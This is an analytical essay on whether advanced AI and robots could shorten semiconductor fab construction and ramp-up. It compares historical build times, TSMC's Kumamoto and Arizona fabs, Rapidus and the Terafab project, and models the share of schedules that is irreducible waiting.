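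Patel says ASML had EUV partly working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. Daniel Kokotajlo bets that superintelligence could build its own machines in under six months. To do that, it would have to reach mass production at least ten times as fast as ASML did, while also replacing suppliers that ASML already had.

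## How fast factories have actually been built, and the Terafab project

Some countries build fabs much faster than others, without advanced AI. The gap between fast and slow projects roughly shows how much of today's schedule comes from local rules, inexperienced crews and business decisions rather than physics. It can't show the physical minimum, because people built even the fastest of these fabs.

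### Thirty years of construction times

The broadest comparison is in *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, or a little over 22 months, to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Region | Average days | Months |
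|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The slowest region took only a third longer than the fastest. Size also made little difference. For very large fabs, which can start at least 100,000 wafers a month, the regional averages ranged from 655 to 731 days.

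The differences are larger in the 2010s. American fabs took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's average rose only from 610 to 642. Chips became far more complicated in both places, so complexity can't explain most of the American slowdown. At Taiwan's pace, the average American fab of the 2010s would have started production nine months sooner. The American figure comes from only 22 projects, though, so a few badly delayed ones could have raised it a lot.

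VerWey partly blames permits. But his count begins when construction does, so it leaves out most of the time companies spend getting permission to build. Getting that permission takes another 12 to 18 months for large American fabs, according to a White House advisory report cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Permits needed later, such as those for using certain chemicals and gases, could still have added to the 918 days.

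Practice building fabs may matter more. The US built 55 fabs in the 1990s but only 22 in the 2010s. China built 75 in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average build time fell from 747 days to 675. Builders seem to get faster as they build more fabs, and Herbert Blaschitz of the construction company Exyte explains Taiwan's lead the same way. AI should be good at closing this kind of gap, because every new crew it directed could start with the experience of all the earlier ones.

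More recent figures show a wider gap. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives Taiwan's average as 19 months from permitting and design to handover. TrendForce, reporting Blaschitz's remarks in early 2025, gave the same number for a single American-owned fab, so it may not be an average. Either way, it is half of the 38 months he gives for the United States, so an American owner who could match the best Taiwanese builders would save about a year and a half without new technology.

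### Could robots build one in three months?

Going from 19 months to three would be a much bigger step. According to Semiconductor Digest, a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel, 5,600 miles of cable and 785,000 cubic yards of concrete. If the job took 35 million hours and robots worked as fast as people, finishing in three months would require about 16,000 robots working at any moment, day and night, compared with an average of about 2,500 over 19 months. If each truck carried ten cubic yards of concrete, one would have to arrive every 100 seconds for the whole three months.

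That would be a very crowded building site, but it is physically possible, and factories elsewhere could assemble large parts of the fab. The order of the work is harder to change, because crews can't seal a cleanroom before it has walls or connect a tool before its pipes are in place. Damon Binder's guess that robots would take three to six months to put up a large industrial building therefore remains possible, but no leading-edge fab has been built nearly that fast.

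Exyte proposes saving time by testing a digital model of the fab before construction starts. Fast digital AI could do this very thoroughly and catch pipes that collide or deliveries that come in the wrong order. This would save the time crews now lose to rework and waiting, but they would still need time to pour the concrete.

An owner could also pay for more workers to build faster. A fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month and sells them for $20,000 each brings in $800 million a month. If a company doubled a $5 billion construction bill to finish a year early, it would bring forward almost $10 billion in sales. Demand for AI chips is so high that companies already have a strong reason to build as fast as they know how.

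### Three fabs with fast buildings and slow starts

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, became famous for its speed, and its first fab in Arizona for its delays. Rapidus's fab in Hokkaido is the most useful comparison for a newcomer. All three took 20 to 22 months to reach an important early milestone, but their timelines diverged after that.

| | Kumamoto | Arizona | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|---|
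| Construction began | April 2022 | April 2021 | September 2023 |
| Early milestone | Fab opened, February 2024 | First tools arrived, December 2022 | First wafers started, June 2025 |
| Volume production | December 2024 | Last quarter of 2024 | October 2027 at the earliest |
| Months from early milestone to volume | 10 | About 23 | At least 28 |
| Months from start to volume | 32 | About 43 | At least 49 |
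| Process | 12 to 28 nanometers | 4 nanometers | 2 nanometers |

The early milestones are not equivalent, since Rapidus was already processing wafers after 21 months, when Arizona had only just received its first tools. Rapidus was arguably the fastest builder of the three, but it will be the last to reach volume production. Its engineers have to learn a new process at a new company, and finishing the building quickly did not help them do that.

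Kumamoto had the easiest start. TSMC had made chips with these processes for years, and none of them needs an EUV machine. The main contractor, Kajima, ran crews around the clock, and TSMC built next to a Sony chip plant in a region with many experienced suppliers. Even so, Kumamoto took 32 months to reach volume production, longer than VerWey's American average for the 2010s. The comparison is a little unfair because volume production comes later than the first production VerWey counted, but it suggests that Kumamoto's reputation for speed comes mainly from how fast the building went up.

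In Arizona, most of the delay came after the tools began to arrive. There were too few local installers, so TSMC brought in experienced workers from Taiwan. Permits also slowed the work, and C.C. Wei complained in early 2025 that every step required one. TSMC did not list late tools among its main reasons for the delay.

AI-controlled robots that could install tools as well as TSMC's best crews might have brought Arizona close to Kumamoto's pace and saved most of a year. They would have made less difference to the time needed to reach full output. Arizona was still ramping up in July 2026, more than five years after construction began. Kumamoto is a poor guide to how long a ramp has to take, because its output depends on demand for older kinds of chips.

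Some projects are slow because the owner has little reason to hurry. TrendForce reported that Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, was delayed to 2025 because promised subsidies hadn't arrived. Samsung then lacked customers for the fab until Tesla signed a large contract in July 2025. *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reports that trial runs may begin in December 2026 and that Samsung plans commercial production in 2027. Intel has delayed its Ohio fab for similar reasons. Such delays raise the average construction time but are not evidence of a physical limit on how fast fabs can be built.

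### What Terafab is supposed to become

Terafab's owner, by contrast, wants it finished faster than anyone in the industry considers normal. Terafab is a joint venture of Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla, which together were worth more than $3 trillion in August 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). The companies want chips for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots and for data centers that SpaceX plans to put in space.

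The project has two sites in Texas. Work on a research fab at Tesla's Austin campus began in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*. The main site is on SpaceX land at Gibbons Creek in Grimes County, about 70 miles from Houston. SpaceX and Tesla announced it in August, and construction had begun by mid-month, as Jin (2026) reported in *Началось строительство гигантского Terafab* ("Construction of the giant Terafab has begun"). Photographs from late September, described in Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026) ("Terafab, the world's largest chip factory"), show the first concrete foundations and steel ready for the next ones.

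Terafab's first phase has a budget of $16.8 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that it will probably use 14A, a process that Intel has not yet brought into volume production. The finished campus would have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space. It would make logic chips and memory, package them together and test them on one site. Chipmakers normally do these jobs in separate factories, and Terafab's owners expect to save time by not shipping wafers between them.

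Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that Terafab's buyers told equipment makers in November that they wanted to produce a million wafers per month after 2032. About 700,000 of these would be memory wafers, roughly as many as Samsung, the largest memory maker, is thought to produce now.

The announced money would not pay for a million wafers a month. At $20 billion for every 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity, that would cost about $500 billion. According to Jin, total investment could reach $119 billion, which would buy about 240,000 wafers a month at the same price. Memory fabs may cost less for the same capacity, but the difference is probably too small to close the gap.

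A million wafers a month would also fall far short of Musk's larger aim of a terawatt of computing power a year. By Dylan Patel's figures for Nvidia's Rubin chips, 300,000 logic wafers a month are enough for about 59 gigawatts of chips a year, and 700,000 memory wafers a month are enough for about 49. Both are around a twentieth of a terawatt. Later chips may draw more power per wafer, but they are very unlikely to draw 20 times as much. The long-term numbers are best read as ambitions, and only the first phase has a schedule that anyone can check within a few years.

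### Partners and tools

Intel joined the project in April 2026, but by October the two sides still hadn't explained how they would work together. TSMC and Musk each wanted to run the fab, although DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) mentioned in November that Musk might reconsider. A partner with a working process could speed up Terafab considerably by sparing it much of the learning that has delayed Rapidus.

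Musk's team has approached much of the world's chip-tool industry. By April it had contacted companies including Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, along with Taiwanese firms that build fabs, according to TrendForce's *TSMC on Terafab* (2026). Samsung suggested that Tesla take more capacity at Taylor instead. In September the Korean company Hanmi reportedly won an order for packaging equipment (Li, *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab*, 2026).

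Terafab's buyers visited Japan in early November and asked some toolmakers to deliver within a few months. One toolmaker called the deadline exceptionally demanding but said it would try to meet it, 金融界 reported in *传特斯拉(TSLA.US)与SpaceX(SPCX.US)规划Terafab月产百万片晶圆 可行性遭质疑* (2026) ("Tesla and SpaceX said to plan a million wafers a month at Terafab; feasibility questioned").

Musk has been vague about EUV machines, the most important tool. When an analyst asked on SpaceX's October call with investors whether the company had ordered any, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up their deliveries, according to Cherney (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* adds that the first machine could sit idle for some time while builders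 finish the experimental facility.

### The target of 2028

In April 2026 Musk was aiming to start making chips around 2029. By October he had set an earlier target of volume production by the third quarter of 2028. He put "big error bars" on it and called the pace "insanely fast". He also said volume production in the third or fourth quarter was at least a possible outcome, a much weaker claim than a forecast. Cherney notes that Musk's companies have often missed the dates he sets.

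The third quarter of 2028 is about two years after construction began at the main site. Kumamoto took 32 months to reach the same stage, Arizona took about 43, and Rapidus will need at least 49. Terafab would therefore have to be about eight months faster than Kumamoto, a fast project by an experienced chipmaker, and more than two years faster than Rapidus.

Wei's estimate of three to five years includes the ramp to full output, so it isn't directly comparable with Musk's two years. If Terafab starts volume production in two years and then ramps at the usual speed, it will reach full output in three to four years, which is in the lower half of Wei's range. Musk's schedule is still extreme because Wei's range is for companies that already know how to make chips, and Wei's figure for a new technology is five to seven years.

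The steps before 2028 look even tighter. On Tesla's call the day after SpaceX's, Musk said the Austin site would start commissioning tools in the first half of 2027 and might produce a first test chip in May or June, as 东方财富网 reported in *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026) ("Musk: Terafab chip factory project is progressing rapidly"). Terafab would have at most about six months between commissioning its first tools and producing that chip. The chip will contain SRAM, a kind of memory that Rapidus still couldn't make reliably about 16 months after its first wafers.

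The first test chip will also probably be made on older lithography machines rather than the EUV machine, unless a partner's fab does the EUV steps. If the EUV machine arrives in mid-2027, setting it up would take several more months even in a finished room. Musk described the test chip as a way to find out whether the factory can make chips at all, and we may learn little from it about whether Terafab can make leading-edge ones.

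The final target is also vague. According to 东方财富网, Musk spoke of making "some kind of useful chip" in volume. A few thousand wafers a month on an older process might meet that target, but they would not compete with anything TSMC makes for AI. A fair test of the practitioners' view would require a leading-edge process, at least about ten thousand wafers a month and a yield high enough to make the chips worth selling.

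### How to read a success or a failure

If Terafab passed that test in 2028, it would show that money, urgency and willing suppliers can get a newcomer from bare ground to volume production in two years. That would be strong evidence against the practitioners who think such a company needs much longer, and it would suggest that much of today's schedule is due to custom rather than physics. It would also make the modelers' claim of months easier to believe, since AI and robots would have to shorten a two-year schedule instead of a four-year one.

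If Terafab succeeded because Intel or TSMC supplied a finished process and the engineers to run it, however, the project would be closer to Arizona than to Rapidus, and it would be little evidence of how quickly anyone can learn a new process. If toolmakers supplied Terafab first, other fabs would get their tools later, and world capacity would grow no faster.

A failure would be more ambiguous. If Terafab were a year late, it would reach volume production in three years, which is faster than Arizona and well ahead of Rapidus, so the delay wouldn't prove that fabs can't be built quickly. A much longer delay would be informative only if the cause were clear. Bad SRAM after a year of wafer runs would support John Coleman's argument that learning cycles take time, and a finished cleanroom with no EUV machines would support Patel's view that ASML is becoming the tightest constraint. A change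 of plan by Musk or a fall in demand for AI chips would support neither view.

None of these outcomes would test what vastly superhuman AI could do. People are running Terafab with help from today's AI, and construction relies on human crews. The AI will keep improving before 2028, so even if Terafab succeeds, it could be hard to tell how much was due to Musk's money and how much to better software. Terafab also won't show what happens when robots build the tool factories, and most of the modelers' case for rapid growth depends on that.

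The SRAM test may be more informative than the 2028 date, and it should come more than a year earlier. If Terafab has large blocks of working SRAM on a leading-edge process by the end of 2027, it will have done in months what Rapidus could not do in well over a year. The next question would be whether Terafab learned the process itself or got it from Intel.

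## Which disagreements are about facts and which about how capable the AI is

John Coleman and the takeoff modelers could agree on everything that happens at Terafab and still disagree about AI, because they assume different levels of AI capability. Coleman assumes AI that does office work very fast, perhaps with robots that replace technicians. Damon Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work in the economy, and Daniel Kokotajlo assumes superintelligence. If all three assumed the same AI, some of their disagreements would disappear, and the rest would be about facts.

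### What remains when everyone assumes the same AI

The table below shows whether each obstacle alone would keep a new fab from reaching full output within a year. For tool supply, it shows whether toolmakers would need more than a year to double their output. "Yes" and "no" mean that both sides' reasoning leads to that answer, and "disputed" means that they still disagree. A few entries are judgment calls because neither side has discussed every case.

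| Dispute | Fast digital AI | Fast digital AI with capable robots | Vastly superhuman AI | Vastly superhuman AI with new manufacturing technology | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit process knowledge | Disputed if chipmakers won't help | Disputed if chipmakers won't help | Disputed if chipmakers won't help | No | An AI company reaches good yield without a chipmaker's files or staff |
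| Wafer runs | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No | A fab lets AI choose the experiments for a new process and publishes the number and length of its learning cycles |
| Tool reliability | No, for proven tools | No, for proven tools | Disputed for redesigned tools | No | A new kind of tool reaches 90% availability within a year of its first delivery |
| Tool supply | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | A new factory for EUV mirrors ships usable mirrors within a year of groundbreaking |
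| Construction | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Builders finish a large leading-edge fab in six months |

The dispute about wafer runs is the most purely factual. It remains under three of the four assumptions because nobody knows how many learning cycles an engineer better than any human would need. Two people could agree on how intelligent the AI is and still disagree about that number.

The dispute about construction is mostly about whether robots can replace human builders. Even Taiwan's experienced human crews need about 19 months, and faster planning won't cut that to three. Tool supply becomes a real dispute only once robots can build and staff mirror factories.

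Reliability matters little for a copy of an existing fab, since its tools have already been through years of improvement. It matters more if AI redesigns the tools, because new tools can be unreliable at first, as EUV machines were in their early years. An AI might find the weak parts much sooner, but it would still have to run the machines long enough for those parts to wear out.

The "no" entries for new manufacturing technology follow from assuming that the AI already has a way around today's fabs. The dispute is then about whether AI could develop such technology quickly. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence might build nanobots within months, and very little that happens in today's fabs could show whether he is right.

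### How much of the schedule is waiting

Rewriting the earlier formula, P + M ÷ s, in shares of the schedule shows how much each side's assumptions matter for a single fab:

T = T₀ × (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

T₀ is the time it takes to build a fab today, f is the share of that time spent on waiting that can't be shortened, and s is how many times faster AI makes everything else. The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs on many processors.

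Suppose a fab takes 48 months today and AI makes everything except the waiting ten times as fast. If half of the schedule is waiting, the fab would then take about 26 months. If only a tenth is waiting, it would take about nine. The table gives the result in months for other values.

| Share that is waiting (f) | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 43 | 39 | 38 | 38 |
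| 0.5 | 36 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Even with no limit on speed, building the fab in six months requires f to be 0.125 or less.

Neither side states a value for f, but each side's figures imply a range. Coleman's growth estimate for the first three years is consistent with a fab being finished seven to ten months early, after 38 to 41 months. If s is 10, that puts his f between 0.77 and 0.84. Binder's assumptions gave 11 to 18 months for a fab whose tools are ready on time, which puts f between 0.14 and 0.31 for the same s.

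This gap matters far more than any disagreement about speed. Raising s from 10 to 1,000 with f at 0.8 saves one month, while lowering f from 0.8 to 0.2 with s at 10 saves 26 months.

Part of the gap in f comes from a disagreement about how capable the AI is. An AI without robots can't make a construction crew work much faster, so the crew's time counts toward f just as waiting does. If construction takes 24 of the 48 months, robots that could do the building would lower f by 0.5, from Coleman's 0.8 to 0.3, which is within Binder's range. Coleman considers robots, but mainly as replacements for the technicians in a finished fab, where there is little time to save.

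The rest of the gap depends on whether the AI can redesign the process. In the hypothetical ramp used earlier, six three-month learning cycles took 18 months, or 0.375 of a 48-month schedule. If the AI has to keep the fab's routine, all 18 months are waiting. If it can choose better experiments and run the fab for speed, three six-week cycles might be enough, and the share, f, falls to 0.09. So f has no single value, and a practitioner who measures it in a working fab gets an answer that is correct for how that fab currently works.

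Even the shorter ramp takes four and a half months of a six-month schedule. That leaves six weeks for everything else, and concrete alone takes about four weeks to reach full strength.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats f as fixed, but a wait that overlaps with other work can start to delay the project when that work speeds up. An EUV machine arrives 18 to 24 months after the order. That causes no delay if the building takes two years anyway. If robots finish the building in four months, the fab waits at least 14 more months for the machine. Someone measuring f in today's fabs would miss this delay.

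A tool's delivery time also depends on how many other fabs have ordered one. A very rich customer could pay to go first, as Terafab's owners may be trying to do, but not every customer can. The formula therefore can't show how fast world capacity would grow.

AI could also create new work. A redesigned tool needs life tests that a copy of an old one doesn't, and a mistake in a design made quickly could cause a delay longer than the time saved.

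A starting point of 48 months is reasonable only for a fab that copies a known process. C.C. Wei puts the total for a new technology at five to seven years. If T₀ is 72 months, the midpoint of that range, finishing in six months would require waiting to make up no more than a twelfth of the schedule.

### Each argument with the other side's AI

Suppose Coleman is right about every physical delay but the AI is vastly superhuman. It could direct robots, so the time he allows for construction crews would no longer apply, and it would not need people to analyze defects or approve changes. The remaining delays are a month for concrete, weeks or months for running in new equipment, and about three months for each trip of a wafer through the fab. If running in the equipment takes two months, these delays add up to six months if the AI gets the process right on its first attempt and 15 months if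 it needs four.

So his physical delays add up to years for a single fab only if the AI has to repeat the slowest one many times. His better arguments that it would have to are about missing information. A sensor may not record the signal that would explain a fault, and some faults appear only after months of production. Intelligence doesn't remove either problem, though a superhuman AI might design better sensors or a process that avoids the fault. His argument that nobody can model how a thousand steps interact is weaker here, because it rests on what human engineers have managed so far.

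Tool supply would still limit how many fabs even a vastly superhuman AI could build. With enough money, it could perhaps equip one fab from the machines ASML already makes. To equip fifty, it would have to multiply the output of mirror makers and thousands of other suppliers, or find a way to print chips without those suppliers.

If the modelers assume only fast digital AI, Binder's growth rates no longer apply, because he assumes that machines do all the physical work. For this case, Forethought expects a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output from AI directing human workers. Better guidance would make each worker about twice as productive, better management would make organizations about three times as productive, and people who lose office jobs would double the number of manual workers. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

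Chipmaking probably can't get the full gain, because leading-edge companies have little room for the threefold gain from better management. Without it, the gain is fourfold. If s is 4, a 48-month fab takes 30 months when half of the schedule is waiting and 21 months when a quarter is waiting. Setting s to 4 is generous, because former office workers would need training to install chip tools, and because Forethought's figure measures output, not how quickly a project gets finished.

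With the same limited AI, Coleman's reasoning gives a little over three years and the modelers' gives about two. This gap is much smaller than the one between years and months, and it is mostly about how much AI could speed up human crews. The two sides also come closer to agreement on vastly superhuman AI, at least for one fab with its tools on hand. They would still disagree about how many learning cycles such an AI needs and how quickly it could expand each tool's supply chain.

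They also disagree about how soon capable robots would follow fast digital AI. Coleman considers humanoids extremely unlikely within ten years. Forethought expects companies to automate office work before physical work, partly because robots have much less data to learn from. It notes that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and says that producing millions of humanoids would take years even with a perfected design.

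Chipmakers could speed up fab construction before there were millions of robots. Building a large fab in three months would take about 16,000 robots working at any one time, so 100,000 could build six fabs at once if the chip industry outbid everyone else for them. The mines, power stations and machine shops that supply the toolmakers would need far more robots. Robots could therefore shorten construction times for new fabs well before they made EUV machines plentiful.

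### Proofs, programs and wafers

AI's most dramatic successes in 2026 came in mathematics and software, where a computer can quickly check a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests without waiting for a physical process. An AI that made and checked one attempt a minute would get through about 130,000 in 90 days, the time it takes an engineer who waits for finished wafers to get one result.

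This difference affects how developers train AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

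Some steps in chipmaking can be checked quickly, though. A fab can measure the thickness of a film soon after laying it down, so an AI could practice that step with quick feedback. A fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month, each with a thousand steps, carries out 40 million steps a month, and its records could be valuable training data. But nearly all of those wafers followed the standard recipe, so the records contain little about what would happen if the AI changed it. Final yield and slow wear are harder to learn about, because no quick measurement can substitute for waiting for the results.

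Slow checks also matter once the AI is at work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). If an AI has a 46% chance of success on each try and its failures are independent, it has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Those tries might take an afternoon if each result can be checked quickly.

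If each attempt in a fab needs a three-month wafer run, three attempts in a row take nine months. Running them in parallel helps only if no attempt depends on the results of another. To be as useful in a fab as in software, an AI therefore has to be right more often or find quicker tests.

Choosing which experiment deserves three months of a fab's time takes judgment, and the evidence on AI judgment is mixed. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Still, the newest models reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.5 already chose AI experiments more efficiently than the human experts. AI's judgment seems to be improving quickly, but from a lower starting point than its coding or mathematics.

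AI research has its own version of the dispute about wafer runs. Some economists expected faster researchers to make little difference because they would still have to wait for experiments on scarce computers. Tom Davidson, one of the modelers, thinks recent progress rules out the strong form of that view. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that extra AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of computing power. By the formula, a doubling means that irreducible waiting was at most half of the process, however fast the AI was.

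That should make people somewhat more skeptical when practitioners in any field insist that experiments limit how fast they can progress. It is only modest evidence about fabs, because many computer experiments finish in hours or days, and researchers can run them on small models first. Chipmakers have no small, cheap fab that behaves like a large one. Davidson still thinks it plausible that shortages of computing power will slow AI research later.

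### How soon the stronger assumptions could hold

The evidence for Davidson's view comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the assessment.

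The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in response. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.7-fold speedup to AI itself. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

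That last forecast is close to Coleman's assumption, except that he also requires the AI to work at ten times human speed. If it comes true at the end of 2027, a fab that breaks ground today will be only a year into a schedule of three to five years. The forecast doesn't give a date for capable robots. AI that matches top experts at every task also isn't necessarily vastly superhuman, though Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, expects AI to improve itself rapidly from there.

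METR's public tests are evidence of rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. They found that the length of task AI completes half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now complete 27-hour tasks half the time. If the trend continued, that length would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in a little under two years.

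This date is not very sensitive to errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those estimates, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the estimates could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but that would move the date by only about four months. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that the reanalysis could not test.

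A more serious objection is that everyday work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on tests with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' use of AI. An extrapolation from METR's tests implied that AI should complete tasks of almost 27 hours with 80% reliability by September 2026. Naam's ratios put the real figure at about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine minutes in Google's.

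Weak AI may not explain all of this gap. Naam discusses the objections that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies. But running a fab is more like the messy work inside a company than a test with a clear answer, and it requires reliability well above 80%. So AI may be able to do year-long tasks on METR's scale some time before a chipmaker would let it run a production ramp alone.

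These sources conflict on how well AI performs now, but less on the direction of change. Fast digital AI within a few years is now a reasonable planning assumption, even for someone who gives the AI Futures Project's forecast only half its stated weight. Building a fab in months depends on capable robots and vastly superhuman AI, for which the evidence is much weaker.

### Whom to believe about what

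Practitioners are the better guides to how a fab works now, because they know which steps have to happen in order, what fails, and which supplier is already late. They are less reliable on what could change, because a limit that everyone in an industry works around every day starts to seem permanent. Coleman treated ASML's output of EUV machines as a limit that AI could hardly raise, but within months ASML was planning a large increase simply because customers wanted it.

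In construction, comparing countries helps to separate delays caused by custom from those caused by physics, because the best Taiwanese builders take half as long as American ones. It doesn't help with EUV mirrors, since Zeiss has had no competitor to force it to work faster.

Commercial interests matter too. Wei and Lam both gain if people believe them, whereas Jim Shiely's doubts about simulation go against his employer's interest and so deserve more weight. The same is true of Coleman, who builds AI for fabs but argues that even far better AI would add little to chip output.

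The modelers are more useful on questions that no practitioner has had to face, such as what happens to an industry when labor is nearly free and every factory can help build the next. But their averages can hide a shortage of one tool. Suppose an economy doubles its stock of every kind of equipment each year, except for EUV machines, which double every three years. EUV machines are such a small part of all equipment that the average growth rate barely changes. After five years, there is 32 times as much of everything else but only about three times as many EUV machines. Unless chipmakers have found a substitute or get more wafers from each machine, leading-edge output has also grown only about threefold.

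The modelers have underestimated the pace of AI progress at least once. Three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to a speedup as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer. That error is a reason to take fast scenarios seriously, but also a reason not to rely on the exact dates from a revised model. The forecasters themselves warn that they published quickly and may have made errors.

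Neither group has special expertise on how many wafer runs an AI would need if it were better than any engineer, because practitioners have never worked with such an AI and modelers have never brought up a process. A chipmaker could learn much by giving the same new process to an AI and to a team of its engineers, in separate parts of a fab, and counting how many learning cycles each needed to reach the same yield.
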